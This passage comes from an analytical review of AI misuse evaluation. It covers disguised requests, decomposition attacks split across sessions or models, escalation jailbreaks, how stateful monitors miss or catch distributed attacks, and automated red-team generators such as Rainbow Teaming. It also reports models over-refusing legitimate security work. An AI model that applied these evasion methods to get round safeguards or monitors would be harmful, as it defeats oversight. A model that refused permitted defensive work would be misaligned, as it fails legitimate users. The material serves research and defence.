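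The case shows that the penalty is real but not how large it is. Bianco writes that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, while Hugging Face mentions no delay in its account and says that AI analysis did in hours what usually takes days. The argument about attackers also depends on how good their alternatives are. Bianco believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but that the newest closed models have stronger cyber capabilities. If so, refusing still denies attackers some capability. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Bianco. It recommended that defenders prepare a model of their own and added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

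### Scoring the request and the response separately

Scale AI sells red-teaming services to AI developers, companies and public bodies, and its staff wrote both *Defensive Refusal Bias* and the article on port scanners and cyber misuse. Oathout and colleagues describe a scoring method meant to catch errors in both directions. Graders first rate the user's request without seeing the reply, because the same prompt looks innocent beside a harmless reply and malicious beside a dangerous one.

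The graders then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation must also write the code. The two ratings together determine the severity. Refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure, and Scale's staff write four versions of each topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

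Graders score a request with a cover story on what it actually asks for, so claiming to be a penetration tester (someone paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses) doesn't change the score. This rule is hard to apply in practice. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target, but a dishonest user can falsely claim to own the code.

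In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written misuse prompts covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model's replies were violations on 44% of the prompts. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two.

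The gap is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference, even allowing for the judge's errors and Scale's commercial interest in showing that models need testing. However, the rates come only from misuse prompts, so they fill only the harmful row of the two-by-two table. A model that refused everything would score 0% there, so a rate under 1% could come from excellent judgement or from a model that also refuses the security team's legitimate requests. The rates also pool 20 tactics, so they don't show how much more often a plain request succeeds when a false professional claim is added.

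### GoalFrameBench

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to separate the goal of a request from its framing inside the model itself. They describe a prompt as a function of a goal *G* and a framing *F*. The model complies if

*ω*(*F*)ᵀ (*r* − *b*) > *U*

where *r* lists the rewards of doing the task, *b* lists the penalties for breaking the rules, and *U* is a threshold that the model learned in training. The framing supplies the weights *ω*. If it puts more weight on being useful and less on the penalty, the total can cross the threshold although the goal is the same. The formula borrows from research on how wording sways people's attitudes. It is a way of thinking about the problem, and the experiments do not test it directly.

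To study goal and framing separately, the researchers needed prompts in which one changed while the other stayed fixed. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite known jailbreak attempts and harmless requests, replacing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other. In the museum example, the press officer's explanation might introduce a request for the secret date or for the café's opening hours. With the unframed goals added, GoalFrameBench has 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 pairs with the same framing. The framings include fiction as well as professional pretexts, so results for the whole set don't isolate the effect of disguise.

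The team then trained a small network to turn a language model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulled the goal lists together for prompts that shared a goal, and the framing lists together for prompts that shared a framing. With a clean separation, the goal would account for much of the variation in the goal list and almost none in the framing list. In Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal list and 18% in the framing list, while the framing accounted for 18% and 22%, respectively. The framing list therefore varied nearly as much with the goal as with the framing.

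Farzam and colleagues did not aim for complete separation, since not every goal fits every framing.

The researchers used the framing list to detect jailbreak attempts. The detector learns the framings of about 1,200 benign prompts and flags any prompt whose framing is too different. The version that selects the most informative layer of the network was 74% to 94% accurate across eight small open models. When the researchers tested it on categories of goal absent from the benign examples, the range dropped to 59–83%. Accuracy fell from 94% to 65% with Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 76% to 83% with Llama-3-8B. A change of subject should not affect a detector that responds only to framing, so the large drops fit the evidence that the framing numbers still carried information about goals.

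Better separation would not remove the main difficulty with disguise. A detector of this kind can recognize that a request is framed the way jailbreaks often are, but it cannot determine whether the user is really the press officer, because an honest and a dishonest user who type the same words produce the same activations.

False alarms are a practical problem too. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of benign prompts would exceed it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, and the detector catches 80 of the attacks. It will also flag about 495 benign requests, so roughly six in every seven flagged requests will be benign.

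### Checking the claim, ignoring it, or asking

If the model cannot check a user's claim, someone else can check it before the conversation starts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched such a programme with automated identity checks in February 2026 and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The programme is now called Daybreak, and approved users get fewer refusals on some models. The higher tier, for advanced security assessments, is open only to organisations.

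Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Individuals can use a government photo ID to apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work. Organisations that attack systems professionally need evidence such as accreditation or their testers' recognised certificates. Those testing the most critical infrastructure go through a review involving the US government.

Verification works well for checking who a requester is, but less well for checking whether they have permission, because an approved firm can still attack a system whose owner never agreed. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on their word. Anthropic also retains usage data, with some exceptions, to help monitor for misuse, but it still has to take a requester's purpose on trust.

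Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks, which does little to help a company that discovers an intrusion before it has applied. Both developers warn that approved users may still meet refusals. The programmes also add a case for red teams to test, namely whether a user who merely claims to be verified gets anything reserved for verified users.

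*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) assumes that permission cannot be reliably verified. It proposes that agents, which act on computer systems as well as answering questions, should base refusals partly on the environment they are operating in, and should always refuse offensive work in government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. An environment is harder to fake than a written claim, but the absolute rule would also stop the authorised power-grid testers for whom Anthropic created its highest tier.

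Another approach is to disregard the story and judge the content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents two requests for the same actions, which involve collecting passwords and deleting logs. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other because their preambles differed. The paper proposes rating a request on five properties: how much of an attack the reply would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the reply would supply, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Experts who labelled examples for the paper ignored the stated intent.

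A policy that works this way gives users no reason to lie, but an honest explanation doesn't help them either. That is tolerable if they can get help elsewhere. The real press officer can get the date from a colleague, so the museum's public assistant can safely refuse everyone, but a defender in the middle of an intrusion may have nobody else to ask. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary from the company behind the research, acknowledges that the framework also has practical limits. Experts have to rate prompts by hand, and rating them one at a time misses a harmful task that a user has spread over several prompts.

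Linder and colleagues may go too far in treating an openly malicious preamble as irrelevant because it leaves the technical substance of a request unchanged. Hardly anyone has a motive to confess falsely to a harmful plan, so a confession is much better evidence of intent than an assurance of good faith. Anthropic's rules reflect this by prohibiting any request with stated malicious intent, even from verified users. In the pair of requests that Linder and colleagues present, the more worrying result is that the models complied when the preamble changed, since the paper's experts saw limited defensive value in the requested actions.

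Judging content also requires knowing which answers are safe, and an answer that leaves out the details can still be unsafe. In the OpenSafeIntent tests, graders found 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers in which the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. These rates suggest that Uppaal and colleagues are right to advise against treating vagueness as protection, but they don't show that vagueness makes an answer less safe, because models may have kept their high-level answers for the riskiest requests.

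A model can also ask what the user means. In the experiment on standing instructions, telling models to clarify unclear requests raised the share of replies containing a clarifying question from 32% to 47%. It did not help them separate harmful from safe requests, as *d′* was 2.28, compared with 2.46 under instructions to answer. The measure is somewhat unfair to models that ask for clarification, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even when the request was harmful and the model had provided none of what the user wanted.

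If the assistant asks the visitor why she wants the date, she can give another answer that it cannot check. The assistant may learn that a harmless answer is enough if it instead asks whether she needs the exact day or only wants to know when to book a school trip, though agents working alone often have nobody to ask.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list each reading of an ambiguous request with its own answer, which avoids an extra exchange with the user. They tested this on conversational questions and on translating natural language into formal queries. A complete list of readings for a dual-use request would include the harmful one, so the model would still have to decide which answers to leave out.

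## Splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts

Decomposition may not involve any story that a safeguard could check for deception. A visitor who asks the museum's assistant whether the next exhibition opens in spring has told no lie, and the museum may be happy to tell her. Any harm comes from combining that answer with others.

Researchers use the word "decomposition" for four different arrangements, which differ mainly in how much somebody has to read before the goal shows.

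| Where the parts are | What a safeguard must read to recognise the goal | Does any one reply break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments within one prompt | That prompt and its reply | Yes |
| Gradual escalation over a conversation | The conversation so far | Often the last one |
| Separate requests across sessions or accounts | All the sessions involved, linked together | Often none |
| Work divided among several models | Records that no single company holds | None from the model with safeguards |

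### Where the parts can be

A user can split the wording of a forbidden request into fragments within one prompt and have the model reassemble them. A filter that looks for forbidden phrases may find none. But the safeguard still receives the whole request, and the reply contains the whole forbidden result, so a check on replies has a fair chance of catching it. This is an ordinary jailbreak with disguised wording, as in the 2023 tests that split up sensitive words.

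Escalation spreads the request over a conversation that starts harmlessly and moves towards the goal. A filter that checks only the newest message misses this progression. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks of this kind that a detector must consider the dialogue history. That history is normally available, since the model needs it to reply.

Now suppose the museum's assistant gets three questions in separate conversations, either from three visitors or from one visitor on three different days. A safeguard that checks each conversation separately, even in full, would detect only small talk, because each conversation contains only part of the goal. The museum has all three records but no obvious reason to combine them.

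Combining the museum's records would not help either if the attacker divided the work among several models. A capable model with good safeguards does the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model without safeguards does the rest, perhaps on the attacker's own computer. The company that runs the capable model has a record of only the harmless parts.

In their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) sort multi-turn attacks partly by how much a defender has to observe: one turn, one session, or several linked sessions. The widest level still assumes that one defender can link the records, which isn't true when a model runs on somebody's own machine.

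### Escalation or persistence?

A long conversation gives an attacker more attempts, so a high success rate over many turns doesn't by itself show that escalation works. Li and colleagues tested four models, all now old, with a single direct request, the same request repeated with small changes of wording, and a conversation that led up to the request gradually. Single requests succeeded 5–43% of the time, depending on the model, and repetition raised that range only to 9–45%. Gradual conversations of about the same length as the repeated attempts succeeded 44–96% of the time.

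Their second experiment, on seven open models, gave weaker support. Escalation did better than equally long conversations that stayed mild throughout on five of the models, and no better or worse on the other two. In Cisco's tests of closed models, escalation had the lowest success rate of the five multi-turn strategies.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of conversations, reports that prompts that look benign alone can draw harmful answers in a conversation, including in categories where single prompts rarely succeed. The comparison may overstate how much more effective conversations are, because the benchmark groups them by how many turns a successful jailbreak took.

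The number of turns and retries an attacker is allowed also affects the result. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. The ranking changed substantially when they fixed the number of turns and retries, and when they changed the judge. Some attacks had looked strong largely because their inventors had allowed more tries. A success rate for a multi-turn attack therefore means little unless the study also reports the judge and the limits on turns and retries.

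Results for single prompts and for conversations can also diverge, and pooling them can obscure the difference. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns.

### When every reply is acceptable

In an ordinary jailbreak, the model does something its rules forbid, and the developer can train it not to do so again. When the parts are in separate sessions or go to separate models, there may be no fault to correct, because each reply may be one the developer wants the model to give. The museum could train its assistant never to discuss seasons, but then the assistant would also fail the teacher who is planning a school trip.

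A judge that reads replies one by one misses this kind of success, so a test also needs a collector, a person or program that takes the attacker's role and tries to complete the goal from the replies. The judge then scores the finished product. The score depends on the collector's skill as well as on the target, so a low score may only mean that the collector was poor.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt ran a test of this kind in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They built on a 2023 argument by David Glukhov and others that refusals cannot guarantee safety, because some malicious tasks consist entirely of benign ones. Jones and colleagues extended this to tasks that also have malicious parts easy enough for a weak model to do.

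One of their tasks, tested on 300 examples, was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Working alone, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded on none because it refused, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded on 2%. When the task was split up and Llama did every part, the rate was 3.3%. When Opus did the harmless part and Llama did the rest, it was 43%. The 3.3% result shows that the gain came from using two models and not from splitting the task.

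This was the most dramatic pair. Mistral 7B, another weak model, scored 24% alone and 50% with help from Opus. The questions were synthetic, GPT-4 judged the answers, and every model in the study is long obsolete. The researchers also did not try hard to jailbreak the stronger models, and an attacker at the time might have done better by jailbreaking them.

The argument has held up better than the numbers. Opus never produced a malicious output in the successful combinations, so even a model that always avoids malicious outputs could have been misused in the same way. A developer also cannot establish a model's safety once and for all before release, because another company may later release a model that supplies the missing part of a harmful task. This is why Jones and colleagues distinguish the risk from jailbreaking.

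### A benchmark for the gain

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this threat called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). A stateful defence remembers earlier requests. They assume the attacker cannot answer a harmful question alone but has two models, a weak one that will answer anything and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. They also assume the defender can trace requests to one account across sessions.

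The benchmark measures misuse uplift, the extra success that the strong model gives the attacker. For a set of tasks *T*,

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*)

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks completed with the strong model's help and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

The definition limits which questions the benchmark can use. If the weak model already knows the answer, the attacker doesn't need the strong one and the uplift is close to zero. If the strong model answers the question when asked directly, the attacker doesn't need to split it up, and the test provides no information about safeguards. Many existing questions are unsuitable for this second reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set on hazardous knowledge. Finally,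 some capable model must be able to answer the question when it doesn't refuse, or no attack could succeed.

Brown and colleagues had a model write thousands of candidate questions and kept the roughly 1% that met all three conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. They counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, and no expert checked the answers.

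On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The best jailbreak tested raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and the best jailbreak raised this more than decomposition did (88.7% against 82.0%). Decomposition therefore helped most where the model refused most often. On questions that the model would answer anyway, it made the results worse.

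The uplift in the GPT-5 result is around 25 percentage points, not 50, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right and the weak model did little better than that. GPT-5 also answered fewer than half of the parts, so many of them evidently did not pass as harmless.

The choice of weak model matters even more. Most of the results use Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had also helped to select the questions by getting them wrong. The researchers repeated the test with much larger open models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone, and the uplift was 10 points with GPT-5's help and 20 with Gemini's. Qwen3-235B scored 73% alone, and the uplift was 12 points with Gemini's help and zero with GPT-5's.

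The uplift was much larger for Llama 3.1 405B, at 37 and 47 points, but that model scored only 34% alone because it often refused. The researchers assume that attackers can remove refusals from open models, so its true baseline is probably higher. The zero uplift for Qwen3-235B is also somewhat circular, because correct answers were defined as those on which three models agreed, including a Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-V3, which is also open-weight. The benchmark thus consists of questions that open models could already answer when they didn't refuse. It shows what a strong guarded model adds for an attacker with a small model, or perhaps for a novice, since Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in for one. It is much weaker evidence of what the same model adds for someone with the best open model of the day.

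Decomposition helped less on the cybersecurity questions. The models refused these questions less often, so asking directly already worked fairly well and left less room for improvement. There were only 15 questions, so one answer changes a score by almost seven percentage points, and the smaller gain is weak evidence that decomposition matters less in cybersecurity.

### Could the attacker have looked it up?

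The main objection to treating decomposed help as a danger is that innocent-looking questions tend to have answers anyone can find. In January 2025 an attacker blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT. Brown and colleagues cite press reports that his questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They rightly present the case as evidence that real misuse is spread over questions like this one. But a search engine would also have answered that question, and the reports do not show that ChatGPT made the attack easier.

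The reply is that a test should measure what the model adds to the help already available. Jones and colleagues point to earlier work on this "marginal risk", and the uplift formula is meant to measure it. Brown and colleagues criticise older benchmarks because internet searches and unguarded open models can solve most of their tasks.

Their benchmark only partly answers the objection. Its baseline is a weak model with no search engine, so some of the measured uplift may be facts that a search would have found. A stricter test would run the same attacker twice with the same time, search engine and open models, and add the guarded model in only one of the runs. Uplift studies with human volunteers come closer to this but cost more. The baseline also changes whenever a capable new open model is released, because attackers can use it too.

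The objection has limits. A novice may not know what to search for or how to tell whether an answer fits. A provider's service may also run a model far faster than an attacker's computer can, or connect it to better tools. Brown and colleagues count both as real uplift, even if the attacker has a copy of the same model. In the museum example, if the season and weekday are already on a public events page, refusing to give them protects nothing and frustrates people who ask.

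### Linking requests

If no single request shows the goal, the remaining defence is to read several together. Brown and colleagues first measured how well a detector judges requests one at a time, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but 0.60 on the parts of decomposed questions. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

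They then built a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious requests and reads them together. With a larger model as the reader, AUC for ranking users rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But when they set the monitor to catch 90% of cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct.

A monitor that checks each account separately also fails if the parts come from different accounts, and something similar happened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on cybersecurity exercises with the work spread over separate accounts. A standard monitor, which scores one agent's transcript at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

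Their alternative scores each request in the usual way, groups similar requests from different accounts, and runs a second model when suspicion builds up in a group. They hid the attacks in simulated traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the standard monitor caught 75.0% of campaigns and wrongly interrupted 2.72% of harmless conversations. The new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% and interrupted 2.35% to 3.09%, depending on its settings. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the standard monitor caught 55% when both monitors interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations.

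The improvement is real but moderate. The study describes standard monitors as structurally blind to such attacks, but they caught 55% or 75% of campaigns, so at least some of the parts must have looked suspicious on their own. The simulation's ratio of harmless to harmful traffic also favors the defender, since misuse on a large public service is presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

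Six red-teamers attacked the system for two months, and it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. This unplanned finding may turn out to be more useful. The researchers do not claim to have solved the problem, and a determined attacker could still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

### When a flag counts

These studies mostly ask whether a monitor catches an attack at all. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also ask when. They first separate direct harm, where one message is enough to achieve a harmful goal *h*, from decomposed harm, where a series of requests *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*k*</sub> achieves it only together:

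*q*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *q*<sub>*k*</sub> ⊨ *h*, but *q*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊭ *h* for every *i*

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". The benchmark's two tracks cover decomposition and prompt injection, in which outside text, such as an email, contains instructions that hijack an agent. The benchmark defines direct harm but does not test it, so its results can't show how much harder decomposed harm is to detect than direct harm.

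Suppose the museum's assistant can now open files and send email, and a visitor leads it in small steps towards emailing the secret date to a newspaper. The assistant finds the newspaper's address, drafts a polite note, opens the confidential calendar and sends the message. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls within a set period. The period starts when the agent first commits to something harmful in itself, here its decision to open the calendar, and ends at the action that carries out the whole goal, here sending the email. A flag when the assistant looks up the newspaper's address is too early, because plenty of honest visitors might want it, and a flag after the email is sent is too late.

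The decomposition track has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless counterparts, plus a version of the harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in. The table gives results for four of the 17 monitor configurations, all using Gemma 4 26B. Each percentage is measured at the alarm threshold that gives the best result while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
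|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, rated for the intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, rated for the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that one step extracts and another rates | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

By the usual measures, the monitors appear to have nearly solved the task, but even the best one placed its first flag in the window only half the time. Almost all the misplaced flags came too early. A provider might accept early flags because they still stop the attack, and many were on steps that prepared for the harm, but honest users often ask for the same steps. The scoring is also fairly strict. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five configurations where the researchers tried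 it. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, and choosing them in advance would have lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

The monitor that read only the current message reached an AUC of 0.904, which is surprisingly high for attacks meant to be undetectable from any single message. It probably scored this well because it rated the agent's actions rather than the user's requests, and in many of the transcripts the agent did something plainly harmful well before the final request. These attacks are therefore easier to spot than ones in which every part is harmless, and the high scores may not carry over to those. One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and other models chose where each window started. Two of these other models chose the same starting message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts that the researchers checked.

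Rating the agent's actions also works better against prompt injection, where the user's requests are innocent. The monitor that rated actions scored 0.985, while the one that rated the intent of the tasks scored 0.521, which is close to guessing.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

If a service has a million harmless conversations a day, a monitor that interrupts 1.47% of them would interrupt 14,700 a day. When a monitor links requests, users may also find an interruption hard to understand or appeal, because the cause could be something they asked last week or something a stranger asked from another account.

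Monitors also flag users whose requests the model has already refused. Pramod and colleagues tested this with transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. With most of the models tried, monitors that rate actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Some providers may want to know about such users, since a refused attempt can be evidence of intent. But nothing harmful happened in these conversations, and each flag may send a private exchange to a human reviewer. The researchers call monitoring surveillance of users.

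A provider can link requests only if it keeps them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the release. The newsletter article *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal* attributes the requirement to attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of variations on one prompt. The 30-day period also limits the defence, since a monitor cannot link a request to one that the provider has deleted.

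Retaining conversations for longer would catch slower attackers, but it would also expose more of everyone else's conversations. Brown and colleagues suggest in their 2025 benchmark that providers could strengthen identity checks by borrowing the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. This would make it harder to spread requests over throwaway accounts, but it would also end anonymous use for people with legitimate reasons for privacy.

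The retention policy also limits some red-team testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test prompts from Fable 5 because of the policy. They had reason to be careful, since a test prompt loses its value if it leaks into training data, but as a result the model was not tested on those prompts.

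## How generators build varied task sets

Old prompts soon lose their value as tests, so evaluators keep needing new tasks, and many use a language model to write them. But writing is only one of several steps, and a mistake in any of the others can spoil the whole set.

### From a policy to checked tasks

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The policy | Goals, each with a test of success |
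| Assigning framings | Goals and a list of framings | A grid of combinations |
| Writing | One combination at a time | Candidate tasks |
| Filtering | Candidate tasks | Fewer tasks, without copies or tasks that have lost their goal |
| Running | The remaining tasks | The target's replies |
| Judging | Replies and the original goals | Scores |
| Human review | A sample of tasks, replies and scores | Corrections and an estimate of the judge's errors |

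Suppose the museum's policy tells its assistant to keep unannounced plans and private information confidential and to make no commitments on the museum's behalf. A red team turns this into five goals: getting the assistant to reveal the next exhibition's opening date, next year's ticket price, the name of a lender who wants to stay anonymous, and the staff discount code, and getting it to promise a refund. Each goal needs its own test of success. A judge can check a date against the calendar, but somebody has to decide whether "I'm sure they'll give you your money back" counts as a promise. The method in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pairs each goal with its own success criteria before training a generator.

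Teams that skip this step let the judge define the goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that many automated methods use a general safety classifier as the judge. The classifier may recognise many kinds of harm while the generator learns to elicit only one, such as profanity.

Combining the five goals with four framings (the plain request, role-play, benign disguise and decomposition) gives a grid of 20 cells. Two of the decomposition cells make little sense, because neither a discount code nor a promise splits easily into harmless-looking parts. The team should mark these two cells as inapplicable so that nobody mistakes them for cells the generator failed to fill.

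The generator then works through the other 18 cells one at a time. If it writes ten candidate tasks for each, it produces 180 in all. Language models tend to repeat themselves at this stage. They also change the goal, so that a task meant to extract the opening date becomes a question about opening hours, which the assistant rightly answers. Padmakumar and colleagues found that their pipeline had altered the details of some goals so much that no task ever succeeded, because the automatic check still looked for the original goal. The resulting success rate of zero would have made the target look perfectly safe to anyone who saw only that number.

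One filter should remove near-copies, and another should remove tasks that have lost their goal. If the first removes 50 tasks and the second removes 22, 108 remain, an average of six per cell. A filter that compares only wording will keep tasks that repeat the same trick in different words, and it may discard a decomposed conversation because its questions are familiar, even if their order is new.

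*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested two filters, one that removed tasks that had drifted off topic and one that removed tasks that no longer asked for anything harmful. Attacks on a small open model succeeded for 95.1% of goals with or without the filters, but the filters reduced the average number of tries needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46.

The target's replies vary from one run to the next, so the museum's team sends each task ten times, which makes 1,080 conversations. The success rate depends on how the team counts the replies. In one experiment, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) generated four replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any was harmful. This method suits a threat model in which users can keep asking for another answer, but it gives a higher success rate than counting each reply separately.

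An automatic judge then compares each reply with the original goal, and people check a sample because such judges make mistakes. In a cybersecurity test by Samvelyan and colleagues, the judge marked every prompt collected against four models as successful, but human experts accepted 80% to 94%. The museum's reviewers should also read conversations that the judge scored as failures, because checking only the successes can catch its false positives but not what it missed, such as a date revealed in pieces.

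### Fixed lists and mined tactics

The simplest design is a fixed list, such as the museum's four framings, Franco's six transformations or FAR.AI's 67 techniques. Every target can get the same tasks, so results are easy to compare and repeat. But a list contains only what its writers thought of, and it becomes outdated.

WildTeaming, the method in the 2024 paper, drew its list of tactics from prompts that real users had typed. The researchers searched two public collections of chats for single-turn conversations in which a moderation system had flagged the prompt or the reply. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the rest for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found about 105,000 instances, which they grouped by meaning into 5,688 kinds.

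The same procedure found only 510 kinds of tactics in 666 jailbreak prompts from the "Do Anything Now" collection. Much of that gap probably comes from the smaller number of prompts, since these older jailbreaks contained slightly more tactics each (6.57 against 6.26).

To write a task, the generator draws several tactics from the pool and applies them to a plain request. On 159 harmful requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming found at least one success for 79.9%, and PAIR, an earlier method in which one model keeps revising a prompt until it works, found one for 78.6%. The gap was wider when each method had to find several clearly different successes for the same request. The success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five of them within 30 tries averaged 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

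Mining finds tactics that an expert might never list, but it misses whatever the chats lack. Single-turn conversations can't show how users spread a goal over several messages. The check against a weak model removed tactics that failed on that model, some of which might have worked on another. The collection also draws only on chats that the moderation system flagged, so it probably has few requests whose harm wasn't obvious from either the prompt or the reply, such as the best benign disguises.

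### Keeping the best task in each cell

A generator that draws from a list doesn't learn from its results. Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, does. It treats the grid as an archive with room for one task in each cell and keeps looking for a better one. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm for evolving a set of solutions that are all good and all different. Once the archive has some tasks in it, each round goes as follows:

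1. The program picks a task from the archive (the parent) and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current tasks work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the new cell, changing the goal and then the framing.
3. The program discards the new task if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target answers, and a judge compares the reply with the one that the cell's current task produced.
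5. The task that drew the worse behaviour keeps the cell.

In the museum's archive, a role-play task about the ticket price might supply the starting text for a disguised one about the lender. Samvelyan and colleagues found that this borrowing produced more successful prompts than writing every task from scratch or rewriting each task only within its own cell.

Researchers often rate a finished archive with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a task. The QD-score (for "quality-diversity") adds up the quality *q* of the tasks *x* in the archive *A*:

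QD-score(*A*) = Σ<sub>*x*∈*A*</sub> *q*(*x*)

Suppose the museum's archive ends up as follows, where each number is the share of ten runs in which the cell's best task achieved its goal.

| Goal | Plain | Role-play | Disguise | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ticket price | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Lender's name | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Discount code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | n/a |
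| Refund promise | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | n/a |

The QD-score is 6.6 and the coverage is 90%, or 100% excluding the two cells that make no sense. This coverage counts every cell that has a task, whether or not the task works. If a cell counts as broken when its best task succeeds at least half the time, only seven cells are broken.

The QD-score also combines breadth and quality in a single number. A generator that filled only eight cells, with an average quality of 0.825, would score 6.6 too. The museum would learn much less from it, because the other cells would have no results.

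Keeping only the best task also overstates the attacker's success rate. If each of six tasks in a cell has a true success rate of 30% and is run ten times, the highest observed rate will be about 49% on average, through luck alone. Rerunning the selected tasks in fresh conversations would correct this.

Samvelyan and colleagues used a 100-cell grid of ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 as judge rated about 92% of the archived prompts successful against two small Llama models and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only prompts kept after a long search, so they can't be compared with a rate for ordinary attempts.

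The wording filter in step 3 discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused a few very effective prompts across many cells. A full archive with 100 different labels can therefore contain many prompts that are nearly the same. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead relaxes the limit of one prompt per cell and keeps every prompt above a quality threshold.

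### Training the generator

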